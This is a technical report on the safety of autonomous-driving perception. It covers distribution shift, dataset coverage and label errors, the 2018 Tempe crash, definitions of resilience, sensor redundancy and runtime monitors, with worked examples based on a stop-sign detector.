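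Broad data may be able to prevent regional drops in performance. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims that its system, which combines camera and lidar, misses 0.49% of objects and that its performance does not vary by region. This seems to contradict the results above, but the data, collected by the chipmaker Qualcomm, covers more than 60 countries. The result is not evidence that a detector will work in a country missing from its training data.

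Distribution shift also affects how a car drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images, only on data from Boston. The error in the planned path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, and the collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Cars in Singapore drive on the left, so some of this loss may be unrelated to how objects look. Adapting the model during the drive recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy.

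### Drops between cameras and over time

Simulation can isolate the effect of the camera setup from other changes. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered identical driving scenes through 14 camera arrangements and tested four 3D object detectors. One arrangement differed from the base version only in having a 90° field of view per camera instead of 65°. Changes of this kind made three of the four detectors fail almost completely. Detectors trained on six arrangements at once, with no more data in total, still lost about 38%, 71% and 48% of their performance on three new ones. The detectors were weak to begin with, with average mAPs between 0.09 and 0.16, so the relative losses may not apply to a production system.

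Bader and colleagues also calculate a distance between two camera arrangements from the cameras' positions, directions and fields of view. For three detectors, the distance predicted fairly well which transfers would be hardest, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 on new arrangements. For the fourth, the correlation was only 0.10. A carmaker could use such a distance to decide which of its car models need separate tests, but not to predict their scores.

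A new mounting position can matter so much because a single camera can estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object touches the road only if the camera's height is known. If a model has learned to expect a camera 1.51 metres above the ground, as in nuScenes, and an engineer mounts it at 0.75 metres, as in the robot-recorded dataset CODa, the estimates can be badly wrong. On a flat road, a model that relied on this cue alone would estimate that a pedestrian 20 metres away was about 40 metres away. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports very low accuracy for a detector trained on nuScenes and tested on CODa, though the scenes in the two datasets also differ. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) avoids that difference by simulating the same scenes from the camera positions of an SUV and a small car.

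Change over time is harder to quantify because none of these experiments recorded the same roads with the same cameras a few years apart. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many detection datasets lack. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If the car then predicted walking pace for a rider travelling at 20 km/h, it could miscalculate when the rider would cross its path.

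### Larger pre-trained models

Many developers now start from a model pre-trained on very large and varied data, in the hope that the data already cover most of what a new city contains. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, provide evidence for this. They assembled over a million images of signs and ran ten transfer tests. For each test, they excluded the target dataset from the training data and, if that dataset came from a single region, all other images from that region. CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions, performed strongly in these tests and on rare signs. However, its pre-training images come from the web and may include signs from the excluded regions. The models also classified signs that had already been cropped from the images, so the result does not cover signs that a detector fails to find.

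In *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026) first trained RF-DETR on 40,000 traffic images from other datasets, with every label reduced to "object" to avoid conflicts between class lists. Together with altered training images and tuning, this pre-training raised mAP from about 23 to 47.5 in a competition on cross-city detection. More pre-training images led to better scores. But the test set mixes images from the training city and a new one, so part of the gain may come from the familiar city.

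In *BMD-45*, by contrast, broad pre-training did not protect RF-DETR from a narrow dataset in the final training stage. RF-DETR builds on a general-purpose pre-trained vision model, yet it scored only 23.2 after training on UA-DETRAC. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a model that processes both images and text on scenes from China and tested it on other regions. Its scene descriptions transferred well, but its predictions of driving behaviour transferred less reliably because they depend on local traffic conventions.

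Pre-training probably helps most when a shift changes how objects look. It cannot provide a model with the height of its camera or the meaning of a sign under local law.

### Detecting drift without labels

Once cars are on the road, their developers receive far more images than anyone can label. They can still check whether these images differ from the training data. Xu first reduces each image to a few numbers, then compares two sets of images by their *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

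MMD² = E[k(*x*, *x′*)] + E[k(*z*, *z′*)] − 2 E[k(*x*, *z*)]

Here *x* and *x′* come from one set, *z* and *z′* from the other, and k measures how similar two images are. If both sets follow the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero.

In 30 comparisons of 1,000 training images with 1,000 night images, the average *p*-value was 0.03. It rose to 0.15 after Xu added generated night scenes, which Xu interprets as a smaller shift. However, a *p*-value of 0.15 does not prove that two sets match, and 0.03 is surprisingly weak evidence for a difference as obvious as the one between day and night images. With millions of frames from a fleet, by contrast, even a harmless difference such as a new road surface becomes statistically significant. The test also does not measure how many more signs the model misses, which developers need to know.

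Another approach is to monitor the model's outputs. The pedestrian classifier described above flags 10.4% of crops when 10% show a pedestrian, and 1.9% when 1% do. If pedestrians look the same as before, engineers can calculate the share of crops that show a pedestrian from the share flagged. But a dirty lens that reduced recall from 95% to about 10% would also lower the share flagged to 1.9%, so engineers cannot tell from the outputs alone whether pedestrians have become rarer or the classifier is missing most of them.

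*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses large pre-trained vision models to detect changes in the input images independently of the perception model. But checking the images cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the images stay the same and only the correct answers change.

Some labels become available during the drive. The National Academies note that the true path of a car or pedestrian is known within seconds of a prediction. If the detector first finds a stop sign at 20 metres, the sign was probably already there at 50, so developers can count the earlier frames as misses. This method overlooks signs that the detector never finds, unless a map records them, so developers still need to label some data by hand. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires repeat tests during operation, with their frequency set by the risk assessment.

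### Unfamiliar inputs and the limits of the ODD

Drift detection compares large sets of images, while a runtime monitor must evaluate each input individually as it arrives. In either case, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input may still lie within the system's operational design domain (ODD). When electric scooters first appeared on city streets, a car approved for city driving was still within its ODD, but its detector's training data contained no scooter riders.

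The reverse can happen when a car designed for highways turns onto a mountain road. The car has left its ODD, but the detector may still work well if the training data included mountain roads. The rest of the car may still be unable to handle the bends. Checking the car's position against a map would detect the mountain road but not the scooter. A monitor for unfamiliar images might detect the scooter, but it should not flag the road, because the training data included similar images.

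## Data coverage and defects in datasets

A detector's training data may lack scooter riders, include few night scenes or have badly drawn bounding boxes. Under ISO/PAS 8800, such a defect is a *dataset insufficiency* if it can lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Developers can find some of these defects by examining the data before they train a model, but only if they have first decided what the dataset should contain.

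### A safety life cycle for data

Training examples serve as part of the specification for a learned component, so missing examples can do as much damage as a missing written requirement. Testing the model may not expose the gap, because developers often take their test images from the same collection as their training images. For this reason, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a life cycle for the dataset as well as for the model. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), which covers all industries, similarly recommends that safety analyses treat data as a "first-class citizen" alongside hardware and software.

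*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the phases of this life cycle. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the stop-sign detector.

| Phase | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the necessary content from the ODD and the model's safety requirements | Ask for stop signs in heavy rain |
| Design | Choose sources, labels and metadata | Decide to record the weather with every image |
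| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | Film the roads and draw the boxes |
| Verification | Check the dataset against its requirements | Count the images taken in heavy rain |
| Validation | Check that the dataset suits its intended use | Find out whether a detector trained on it works in real rain |
| Maintenance | Update the dataset during operation | Add a new design of sign |

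Engineers carry out safety analysis during the first three phases. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data. "No" might lead them to notice that the plan includes no pedestrians at night. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from a hazard, such as driving past a stop sign, and work back to possible causes in the data. Both methods depend on the engineers being able to imagine the defect.

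A dataset can pass verification and still be unsuitable. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations. A set of 10,000 fully annotated images of one street on one sunny afternoon would pass verification, and only validation could show that it is unsuitable for a car that drives at night.

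According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Other documents define some of these terms differently. The Safety-Critical Systems Club considers data complete if nothing is missing or lost, while ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the data to cover the input space. A dataset with no night images may therefore be complete under the first definition, as long as every file is intact, but not under the second if the car drives at night.

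### Requirements for the stop-sign data

Hawkins groups the requirements for the sign detector's data under four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the data match the vehicle and its surroundings? | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera, and all signs are ones found on UK roads |
| Accuracy | Are the labels and boxes right? | Every box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part |
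| Balance | Are there enough samples of each class? | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples |
| Completeness | Does the data include the conditions in which the detector must work? | There are samples for every viable combination of six listed features |

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. A dataset with 1,200 images of every sign, all taken in sunshine, is balanced but incomplete.

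Balancing the classes in a dataset can reduce its coverage of operating conditions. In Hawkins's example, a dataset has too few images of some wildlife warning signs and too many of speed-limit signs. To balance it, the developers merge the wildlife warnings into one class and leave out some of the speed-limit images. Merging does little harm if the car responds to all wildlife warnings in the same way. Leaving out speed-limit images is riskier, because they might include the only ones taken on a rainy night. The developers should therefore check which conditions they are removing.

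The verification data, which people outside the development team use to test the finished model, should not be balanced in this way. According to the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), its purpose is to test models "to breaking point". Ordinary driving rarely combines fog, rain, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, so a development set that represents normal operation is unlikely to contain this case, but the verification set may include it if it lies within the ODD. AMLAS also requires that the developers not see this data, because a model can learn to handle a particular image without becoming robust to the type of failure it represents.

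When difficult signs are much more common in a test set than in traffic, a score on that set does not measure the failure rate on the road. Developers need to report results for ordinary and difficult signs separately, or reweight them to match traffic, before comparing the result with a target.

### Counting the combinations

The completeness requirement refers to these features:

| Feature | Levels |
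|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

They allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if every image of an average class showed a different combination, more than 500 combinations would be missing. A fifth of each class goes to internal testing, which leaves fewer than 1,000 images per class for development.

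Hawkins asks only for *viable* combinations, so the developers can exclude some. If they rule out glare in dense fog and glare in the dark, 1,080 combinations remain. But headlights can cause glare at night, so the developers would have to justify excluding glare in the dark.

In practice, the images are spread very unevenly. If a camera filmed each sign in 30 consecutive frames, 1,200 images would show only 40 signs, and the weather would hardly change within each sequence. Most recordings also show ordinary weather. AMLAS gives a similar example with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obscuration, which give 16,856 combinations. Full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, according to AMLAS, so developers should find the empty combinations and explain why each gap is acceptable.

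Software testers often reduce such a problem by covering all *pairs* of values instead of all combinations. For example, at least one image must show heavy rain together with severe damage, whatever the other four features are. Three pairs of features have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values each, nine have 4 × 3 = 12, and three have 3 × 3 = 9:

3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183

One image covers 15 pairs of values, because it shows one value for each of the six features. Covering every pair takes at least 16 images, since rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of values and each image can show only one of them. About 20 well-chosen images are enough.

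This takes far fewer images, but 16 images include less than 1% of the combinations, and at most 320 of the 847 combinations of three values. The missing ones may well matter, because one of the difficult cases that Hawkins adds to the verification data is a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A detector might find partly hidden signs in fog by day and in clear air at night, but miss them in fog at night. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 images, because rain, fog and glare alone have 64 combinations.

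Pairwise testing suits software that fails every time a certain pair of settings is used. A detector may find one hidden sign in fog and miss the next, so a single image per pair of conditions shows only that the dataset includes that pair. Estimating the detector's failure rate for each pair takes many more images.

### Situation coverage

*Situation coverage* is the share of situations in a defined grid that the tests or data include. The grid describes conditions outside the software. Shahbeigi and colleagues contrast situation coverage with measures of which parts of a program have run. Such measures are of little use for a neural network, because processing a single image runs practically all of its code.

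In the part of Shahbeigi and colleagues' camera grid that deals with wear and dirt, leaving out contradictory combinations reduces the total from 144 to 108.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how finely engineers divide each feature. Suppose the stop-sign images fill 300 of the 1,728 cells, or 17%. If the developers reduced every feature to two levels, such as "rain" and "no rain", there would be only 64 cells, and the same images might fill them all, raising coverage to 100% with no new images. AMLAS therefore calls for an argument to support the levels chosen.

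The grid also covers only the features someone listed. The table above omits snow, the distance to the sign and the background behind it. Adding four distance ranges would increase the number of combinations to 6,912. A dataset with a high coverage figure can therefore still have gaps in unlisted features, although an empty cell is a useful warning of missing data.

### Borrowed and generated images

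The images in Hawkins's example come from German roads, but the car will drive in the UK. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) gives almost the same example of irrelevant data, a dataset containing only German signs for a system meant for UK roads. Hawkins's developers remove the signs that do not apply in the UK.

This is reasonable for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries, but not enough for the full list of signs. Signs that exist only in the UK still have no images after the German ones are removed, so the dataset cannot meet the balance requirement. The remaining signs are also usually on the right side of the road, because Germans drive on the right, whereas British drivers usually see signs on the left.

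The camera also differs, which Hawkins accepts because the two cameras perform comparably and produce images of the same resolution. This justification does not mention the camera's mounting position, which the requirement is also meant to cover. Bader and colleagues' experiments with camera arrangements suggest that the justification should address mounting position, at least for detectors that estimate distance.

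The developers also find too few images with heavy rain, so they create more. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and reviewers check a random sample of the generated images. The reviewers can judge whether an image looks like a rainy road, but not whether it affects the detector as real rain would. AMLAS sets a higher standard for simulated data, requiring developers to identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. They would probably need some real images of heavy rain for comparison.

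Generated rain also adds no new scenes. If the developers add rain to 500 clear photographs, the cells for heavy rain are no longer empty, but they contain the same junctions, signs and traffic as the clear photographs. Training on these images may still help, as generated night scenes did in Xu's experiments. Using them for verification is harder to defend, particularly if the same generator produced the training images, because the detector may have learned to handle the generator's version of rain.

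### Estimating what nobody has seen

A grid can reveal only the gaps that somebody thought of. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the data itself to estimate how often a car will meet something new. Suppose engineers sort *n* observed encounters into scenario types, and *N*₁ of these types occur exactly once. Then

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

We can see why by removing one encounter from the data and checking whether its type still appears among the others. The type is missing if and only if it occurred exactly once, so repeating this for every encounter finds a missing type *N*₁ times in *n* attempts.

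Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with stop signs and the engineers find 120 types, 25 of which occur only once. They can estimate the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type as 25 / 10,000 = 0.25%, without knowing how many types exist in total. At that rate, a car that passes 20 stop signs a day would encounter an unseen type about once every 20 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about 50 such encounters a day.

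The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving. Road recordings easily violate this assumption. If the engineers counted 30 frames of each sign as 30 encounters, no type would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. A fleet that drives the same route every day would also get a low estimate, but it would not hold in another city or after a later distribution shift.

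The engineers must also recognise new types. If software sorts the recordings and labels every scooter rider as a pedestrian, scooters never count as a new type. Defining types broadly has the same effect, because few broad types occur only once. The estimate also doesn't account for severity. An unseen type might be a stop sign with a harmless sticker or a stop sign lying in the road after a crash.

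### Wrong labels, repeated places and rare people

Datasets can also contain the right scenes but label them wrongly. Abrecht and colleagues cite Kang and others, who built a tool to find label errors and discovered several kinds in both public and private datasets. In BDD100K, many images labeled "rainy" show only wet roads, so a developer who counted images with that label would overestimate how well the dataset covers rain.

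Errors in test labels can hide a detector's weaknesses. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 stop signs, but the annotators missed 20 of them, mostly faded or partly hidden ones. The detector finds 945 signs, including two of those 20. Its true recall is 94.5%, which would fail a requirement of 95%. But the testers see 943 detections out of 980 labelled signs and calculate a recall of 96.2%. They also count the detections of the two unlabelled signs as false.

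The measured recall is too high because annotators and the detector tend to miss the same signs. Random label errors would do less harm. Automatic labelling may increase the risk of shared errors, since the labelling model and the detector may miss the same signs if they learned from similar images. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, many developers now use models to produce labels, which reduces costs, but the errors are unpredictable and human review is slow.

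Errors in bounding boxes are subtler. If the left half of a sign is behind a tree, Hawkins requires a box around the whole sign, but an annotator might draw it around only the visible half. A detector that draws the correct box would then have an IoU of 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.75, testers would count its correct answer as both a missed sign and a false detection. Hawkins's developers therefore train annotators to deal with hidden signs and check a random sample of their boxes.

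Test results can also look too good when the training and test sets overlap. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets that developers use to train models to draw road maps. Each has some of the same places in its training and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets by location, the models' performance dropped significantly. Cityscapes avoids this problem by assigning each city to only one set. For the stop-sign data, setting aside 20% of the images at random would not be enough if the images came from video, because frames of the same sign could end up in both sets.

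Some groups of people are rare in any recording of ordinary traffic. Abrecht and colleagues mention wheelchair users. Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians in a test set uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses half of them but only 2% of the other pedestrians. The overall miss rate is 2.05%, so the average nearly hides the problem. To find it, testers have to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users, which requires labels that identify them and enough examples to test.

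Developers can collect more images of such groups, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for rare cases may affect performance on others. Some cases are also impractical to collect. AMLAS gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which nobody can stage safely. Even a carefully labelled dataset may have gaps in coverage. JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian recordings, has detailed labels and a wide range of poses but, according to AMLAS, only a limited range of crossing types.

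### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, while the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system made of the woman:

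| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
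| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 40 metres within the braking limits set by its developers. But the system did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. The system then delayed braking for another second, as it was designed to.

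Two design decisions explain much of this failure. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It also predicted paths partly from the typical goal of each kind of object. A vehicle's goal was to follow its lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The system could still predict from such a pedestrian's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman as one.

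More data of the same kind would probably not have revealed these flaws. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Uber allowed testing at night, so the situation would not have looked unusual in a grid of weather and lighting conditions. Crash records for that stretch of road also showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. More images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification steadier and perhaps prevented this crash. But the software would still have contained the rule that discarded an object's history, which could have caused a failure when another object was difficult to classify.

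The flaws were in the specification, which did not properly provide for people who cross outside crosswalks or for objects whose classification keeps changing. A HAZOP of the effects of misclassification could have revealed them, as could a track test with someone crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unforeseen situation.

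### How far more data can help

Many developers expect that a large enough fleet will eventually record almost everything that matters. They use what Abbaspour and colleagues call a *data flywheel*: cars in use flag likely errors, annotators correct the labels, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026, Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, and Waymo was searching more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving for poor decisions.

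Unlike a fixed grid, this approach finds conditions that no expert listed, and it finds the common ones first. A driver who brakes for a stop sign that the detector missed also provides a correction without any labelling.

Traffic has a *long tail* of situations, each very rare but together too common to ignore. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a finite dataset will always miss some situations, because the variety of the open world is practically infinite. How much it misses depends on how many types of rare situation there are and how often each occurs. Suppose dangerous rare situations of all types together occur once every 100,000 miles. If there are 10,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles, a fleet that drives 9 billion miles will meet all but about one of them. If there are a million types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same fleet will meet fewer than 9%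 of them. About 91% of the rare situations it meets later will be of a type it has never recorded, even though dangerous situations are equally frequent in both cases.

The Good-Turing estimate can help distinguish these cases, because types seen only once keep accumulating if the tail is long. A developer who claims that fleet data has solved the coverage problem should therefore report how the share of new types has changed as the fleet has grown, as well as the number of miles driven.

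The objection also has limits, because a detector does not need to have seen every type of situation. It may recognise an unfamiliar stop sign by its resemblance to familiar ones. But a recorded situation does not help unless someone notices that it matters. The driving system in the Tempe crash reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a data flywheel that relied on such reports would not have selected the recording.

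More data is probably the best remedy for recurring gaps that developers can recognise. It does not correct an incorrect class list or rule, and it cannot show that the remaining unknown situations are harmless. Abrecht and colleagues therefore call for a separate argument that these unknowns contribute little to the remaining risk, supported by field monitoring and, where necessary, by measures elsewhere in the vehicle.

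## What resilience means and how it is measured

However well developers train the stop-sign detector, it will sometimes fail because the fog is too thick or the sun is too low. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on how the rest of the car responds. Engineers call the car's ability to cope with such failures *resilience*, but they disagree on whether it means avoiding harm, continuing to work or getting back to normal.

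### Competing definitions

Delseny and colleagues use resilience as a synonym for *fault tolerance*, the ability of a system to "continue to operate while an error or a fault has occurred". The faults they concentrate on are adversarial inputs and operating conditions that do not match the training conditions. Both can occur while all the hardware and software are working, so ISO 26262 would not treat either as a malfunction.

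A broader definition of resilience, from research on dependable systems and associated with the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, is "the persistence of service that can justifiably be trusted when facing changes". Changes include a new environment as well as faults, so the arrival of electric scooters on city streets would count. The word "justifiably" means that trust must rest on evidence. A car that gets through a fog bank by luck has kept up its service but does not meet the definition, because nobody had good reason to trust it.

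Cybersecurity researchers put more weight on recovery. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, assume that a system has already lost performance. If the same attack hits two equally good systems, the one that keeps more of its performance is more robust. If both lose the same amount, the one that has regained more after a given time is more resilient. Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, a paper on power grids, plot performance over time against a failure threshold. In their example, a first event pushes the system below the threshold. The system recovers and adapts, and a second event no longer takes it that low. They also remark that resilience lacks a coherent definition across fields.

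Scholz and colleagues, who take their vocabulary from ISO/PAS 8800, write that resilience lets an AI system degrade gracefully. They list it with robustness and explainability as a safety-related property of the AI, but they say it is achieved through runtime monitoring and fallback strategies, many of which lie outside the model.

### The four-domain model

Delseny and colleagues relate robustness to resilience in a diagram with four areas, which Scholz and colleagues adapt:

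| Domain | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The model works as expected in the conditions it was designed for | The detector finds a clean stop sign in daylight |
| Robustness | Conditions vary, but performance stays acceptable | It finds the sign in moderate rain |
| Resilience | The model fails, but other mechanisms keep the system from failing | Fog hides the sign, a monitor raises an alarm, and the car stops |
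| Failure | The whole system fails | Nothing raises an alarm, and the car drives into the junction |

It is safer to read the domains in the diagram as outcomes than as sets of operating conditions. The diagram nests them inside one another, which can wrongly suggest that conditions get steadily worse towards the edge. An adversarial patch on a stop sign can defeat the detector on a sunny afternoon, well within the ODD. Scholz and colleagues also write that the nominal domain often corresponds to the ODD, with robustness extending beyond it, but a car approved for heavy rain needs robustness to rain inside its ODD.

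On this reading of the model, resilience is a property of the whole system, so the same trained detector can be part of a resilient car or of one that is not resilient. Suppose the detector misses a stop sign hidden by fog and the car drives into the junction. If engineers add a map of stop signs and let the car brake for mapped signs it cannot see, the same miss moves from the failure domain to the resilience domain without any change to the detector.

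Some models make resilience easier to achieve. If a detector's confidence drops when it is wrong, a monitor can use that drop to detect errors, and Delseny and colleagues suggest that models nobody can explain may be harder to monitor. This is a good reason to require such qualities of a model, but a low confidence value can only help prevent an accident if another part of the car reads it and brakes.

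### A car that stops and never resumes

The definitions give different verdicts on a car that detects fog, pulls onto the verge and stops, but is still there two hours after the fog has cleared:

| Definition | Verdict on the stopped car |
|---|---|
| Fault tolerance | Not resilient, because it has ceased to operate |
| Laprie | Resilient if the service is avoiding harm, but not if it is transport |
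| Recovery | Not resilient, because it has regained nothing |
| Four-domain model | Resilient if "failure" means harm |

The last verdict relies on a definition Delseny and colleagues give elsewhere, that a system fails when it no longer performs its intended function. The stopped car has failed by that definition, although they also describe switching to a safe state as a standard response to errors. A system with two redundant components can detect that they disagree and switch to a safe state. With a third component, it can identify which one disagrees with the other two and keep running. An aircraft on its landing approach cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs the more expensive three-component arrangement.

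A workable definition of resilience for perception has to require that the whole system stays safe once the limits of robustness are exceeded, and that it recovers afterwards. A car that stops and does not resume meets only the first requirement. Recovery also affects safety, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and one that resumes too early in patchy fog returns to the danger it has just escaped.

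### Two sensors and one sun

Redundancy is the usual way to make a system resilient, but it helps only if the redundant parts fail at different times. Suppose each of two forward cameras is blind for 1% of driving time. If their failures were independent, both would be blind for 0.01% of the time. But if half of each camera's blind time comes from a low sun that blinds both (a *common mode fault*), they are blind together for at least 0.5% of the time, about 50 times as often.

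Majority voting between sensors can make matters worse. In a system with two cameras and a radar, two blinded cameras that indicate a clear road will outvote the radar that has detected a stationary lorry.

Delseny and colleagues list ways to make redundant components differ: training data, type of model, development framework, sensor inputs and hardware. Each difference protects against particular causes of common faults. Two networks trained on different datasets may not have the same gaps in their data, but sun glare can still affect both if they use the same camera. Delseny and colleagues add that it is hard to estimate how well such differences prevent common faults, and that for many learned functions no conventional program performs as well. A weaker conventional program is still sometimes enough as a backup. In one arrangement they describe, a neural network controls the system until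 a decision block detects an error and hands control to a simpler controller with lower performance but stronger assurance.

In this example, each camera could pass all its own robustness tests. The danger comes from the overlap between their failures, which no test of a single component measures.

### Depth, duration and delay

If resilience includes recovery, engineers can measure how much performance a system loses and for how long. For example, two cars travelling at 80 km/h might meet the same fog. Car A slows to 40 km/h for ten minutes, car B stops for two minutes, and both then return to 80 km/h.

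| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss of speed | 50% | 100% |
| Duration of the loss | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Distance lost | 6.7 km | 2.7 km |
| Share of normal speed after 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| Share of normal speed after 5 minutes | 50% | 100% |

Car A does better on depth, and car B does better on duration and distance. Linkov and Kott compare systems with equal initial losses at a fixed time. Under a fixed-time comparison, car A does better after one minute and car B after five, so anyone who sets a recovery time as a requirement has to justify it. The figures don't show whether either car was safe, because 40 km/h may have been too fast for the fog.

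For safety, the time between the loss of perception and a safe state matters more. Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, when its camera becomes blind:

| Step (illustrative) | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the problem | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| The system decides to brake | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² | 4.0 s | 40 m |
| Total | 5.5 s | 70 m |

The car would stop short of a lorry 100 metres ahead. If it instead handed over to a driver who needed four seconds to react, it would take 140 metres to stop and would hit the lorry.

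The available time can be much shorter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At an assumed ten frames per second, that is 1.4 seconds from the first miss, which is less than the 1.5 seconds that the monitor and decision steps in the table alone take.

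### Remaining risk

Engineers can combine these steps into an estimate of how often the system still ends up in danger. The simplest version is a product:

*e* · *p* · *m* · *f*

Here *e* is the exposure, such as the share of stop signs that the car passes in dense fog, and *p* is the probability that the detector then fails to detect the sign in time. The monitor overlooks this error with probability *m*, and the fallback fails with probability *f*. With illustrative values of 1%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the result is one dangerous event per 100,000 stop signs. The risk is this result multiplied by the severity of the harm.

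This product assumes that either the monitor or the fallback can prevent the crash on its own. Usually the fallback starts only when the monitor raises an alarm, so the car is in danger if the alarm is missing or if the fallback fails after an alarm:

*e* · *p* · (*m* + (1 − *m*) · *f*)

With the same values, there are now 2.9 dangerous events per 10,000 signs, 29 times as many as before. A fallback that works without an alarm, such as an independent emergency brake, therefore improves safety far more than you would expect from its failure rate alone.

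The factors also depend on one another. The relevant value of *m* is the monitor's miss rate for the detector's errors in fog, which may be much higher than its average miss rate over all conditions. If the monitor misses 60% of these errors instead of 10%, the result rises to 12.4 dangerous events per 10,000 signs.

Salvi and colleagues calculate a similar product for their stopped-vehicle example. They put the rate of hazardous misses at 0.23 per frame and assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every miss causes a crash. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames per second. They call the second assumption conservative, and it clearly is, because the tracker can bridge eight missed frames. But if a crash required 14 consecutive misses, each independent of the others, 0.23 would fall to about one in a billion. The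 true figure lies somewhere between these extremes, because the same glare or fog tends to cause consecutive misses. To find it, developers need data on how long runs of misses last, which a test on separate photographs cannot provide.

### How runtime monitors work

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the model's input or output can be trusted. It may look at the input, the output or the model's internal state.

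*Distance* monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance

d(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) )

where *x* lists the features of the input, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A frame two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A frame equally far above average in brightness but equally far below in contrast, as in daytime fog, has a distance of 8.9. Either feature on its own would look no more unusual in the second frame than in the first.

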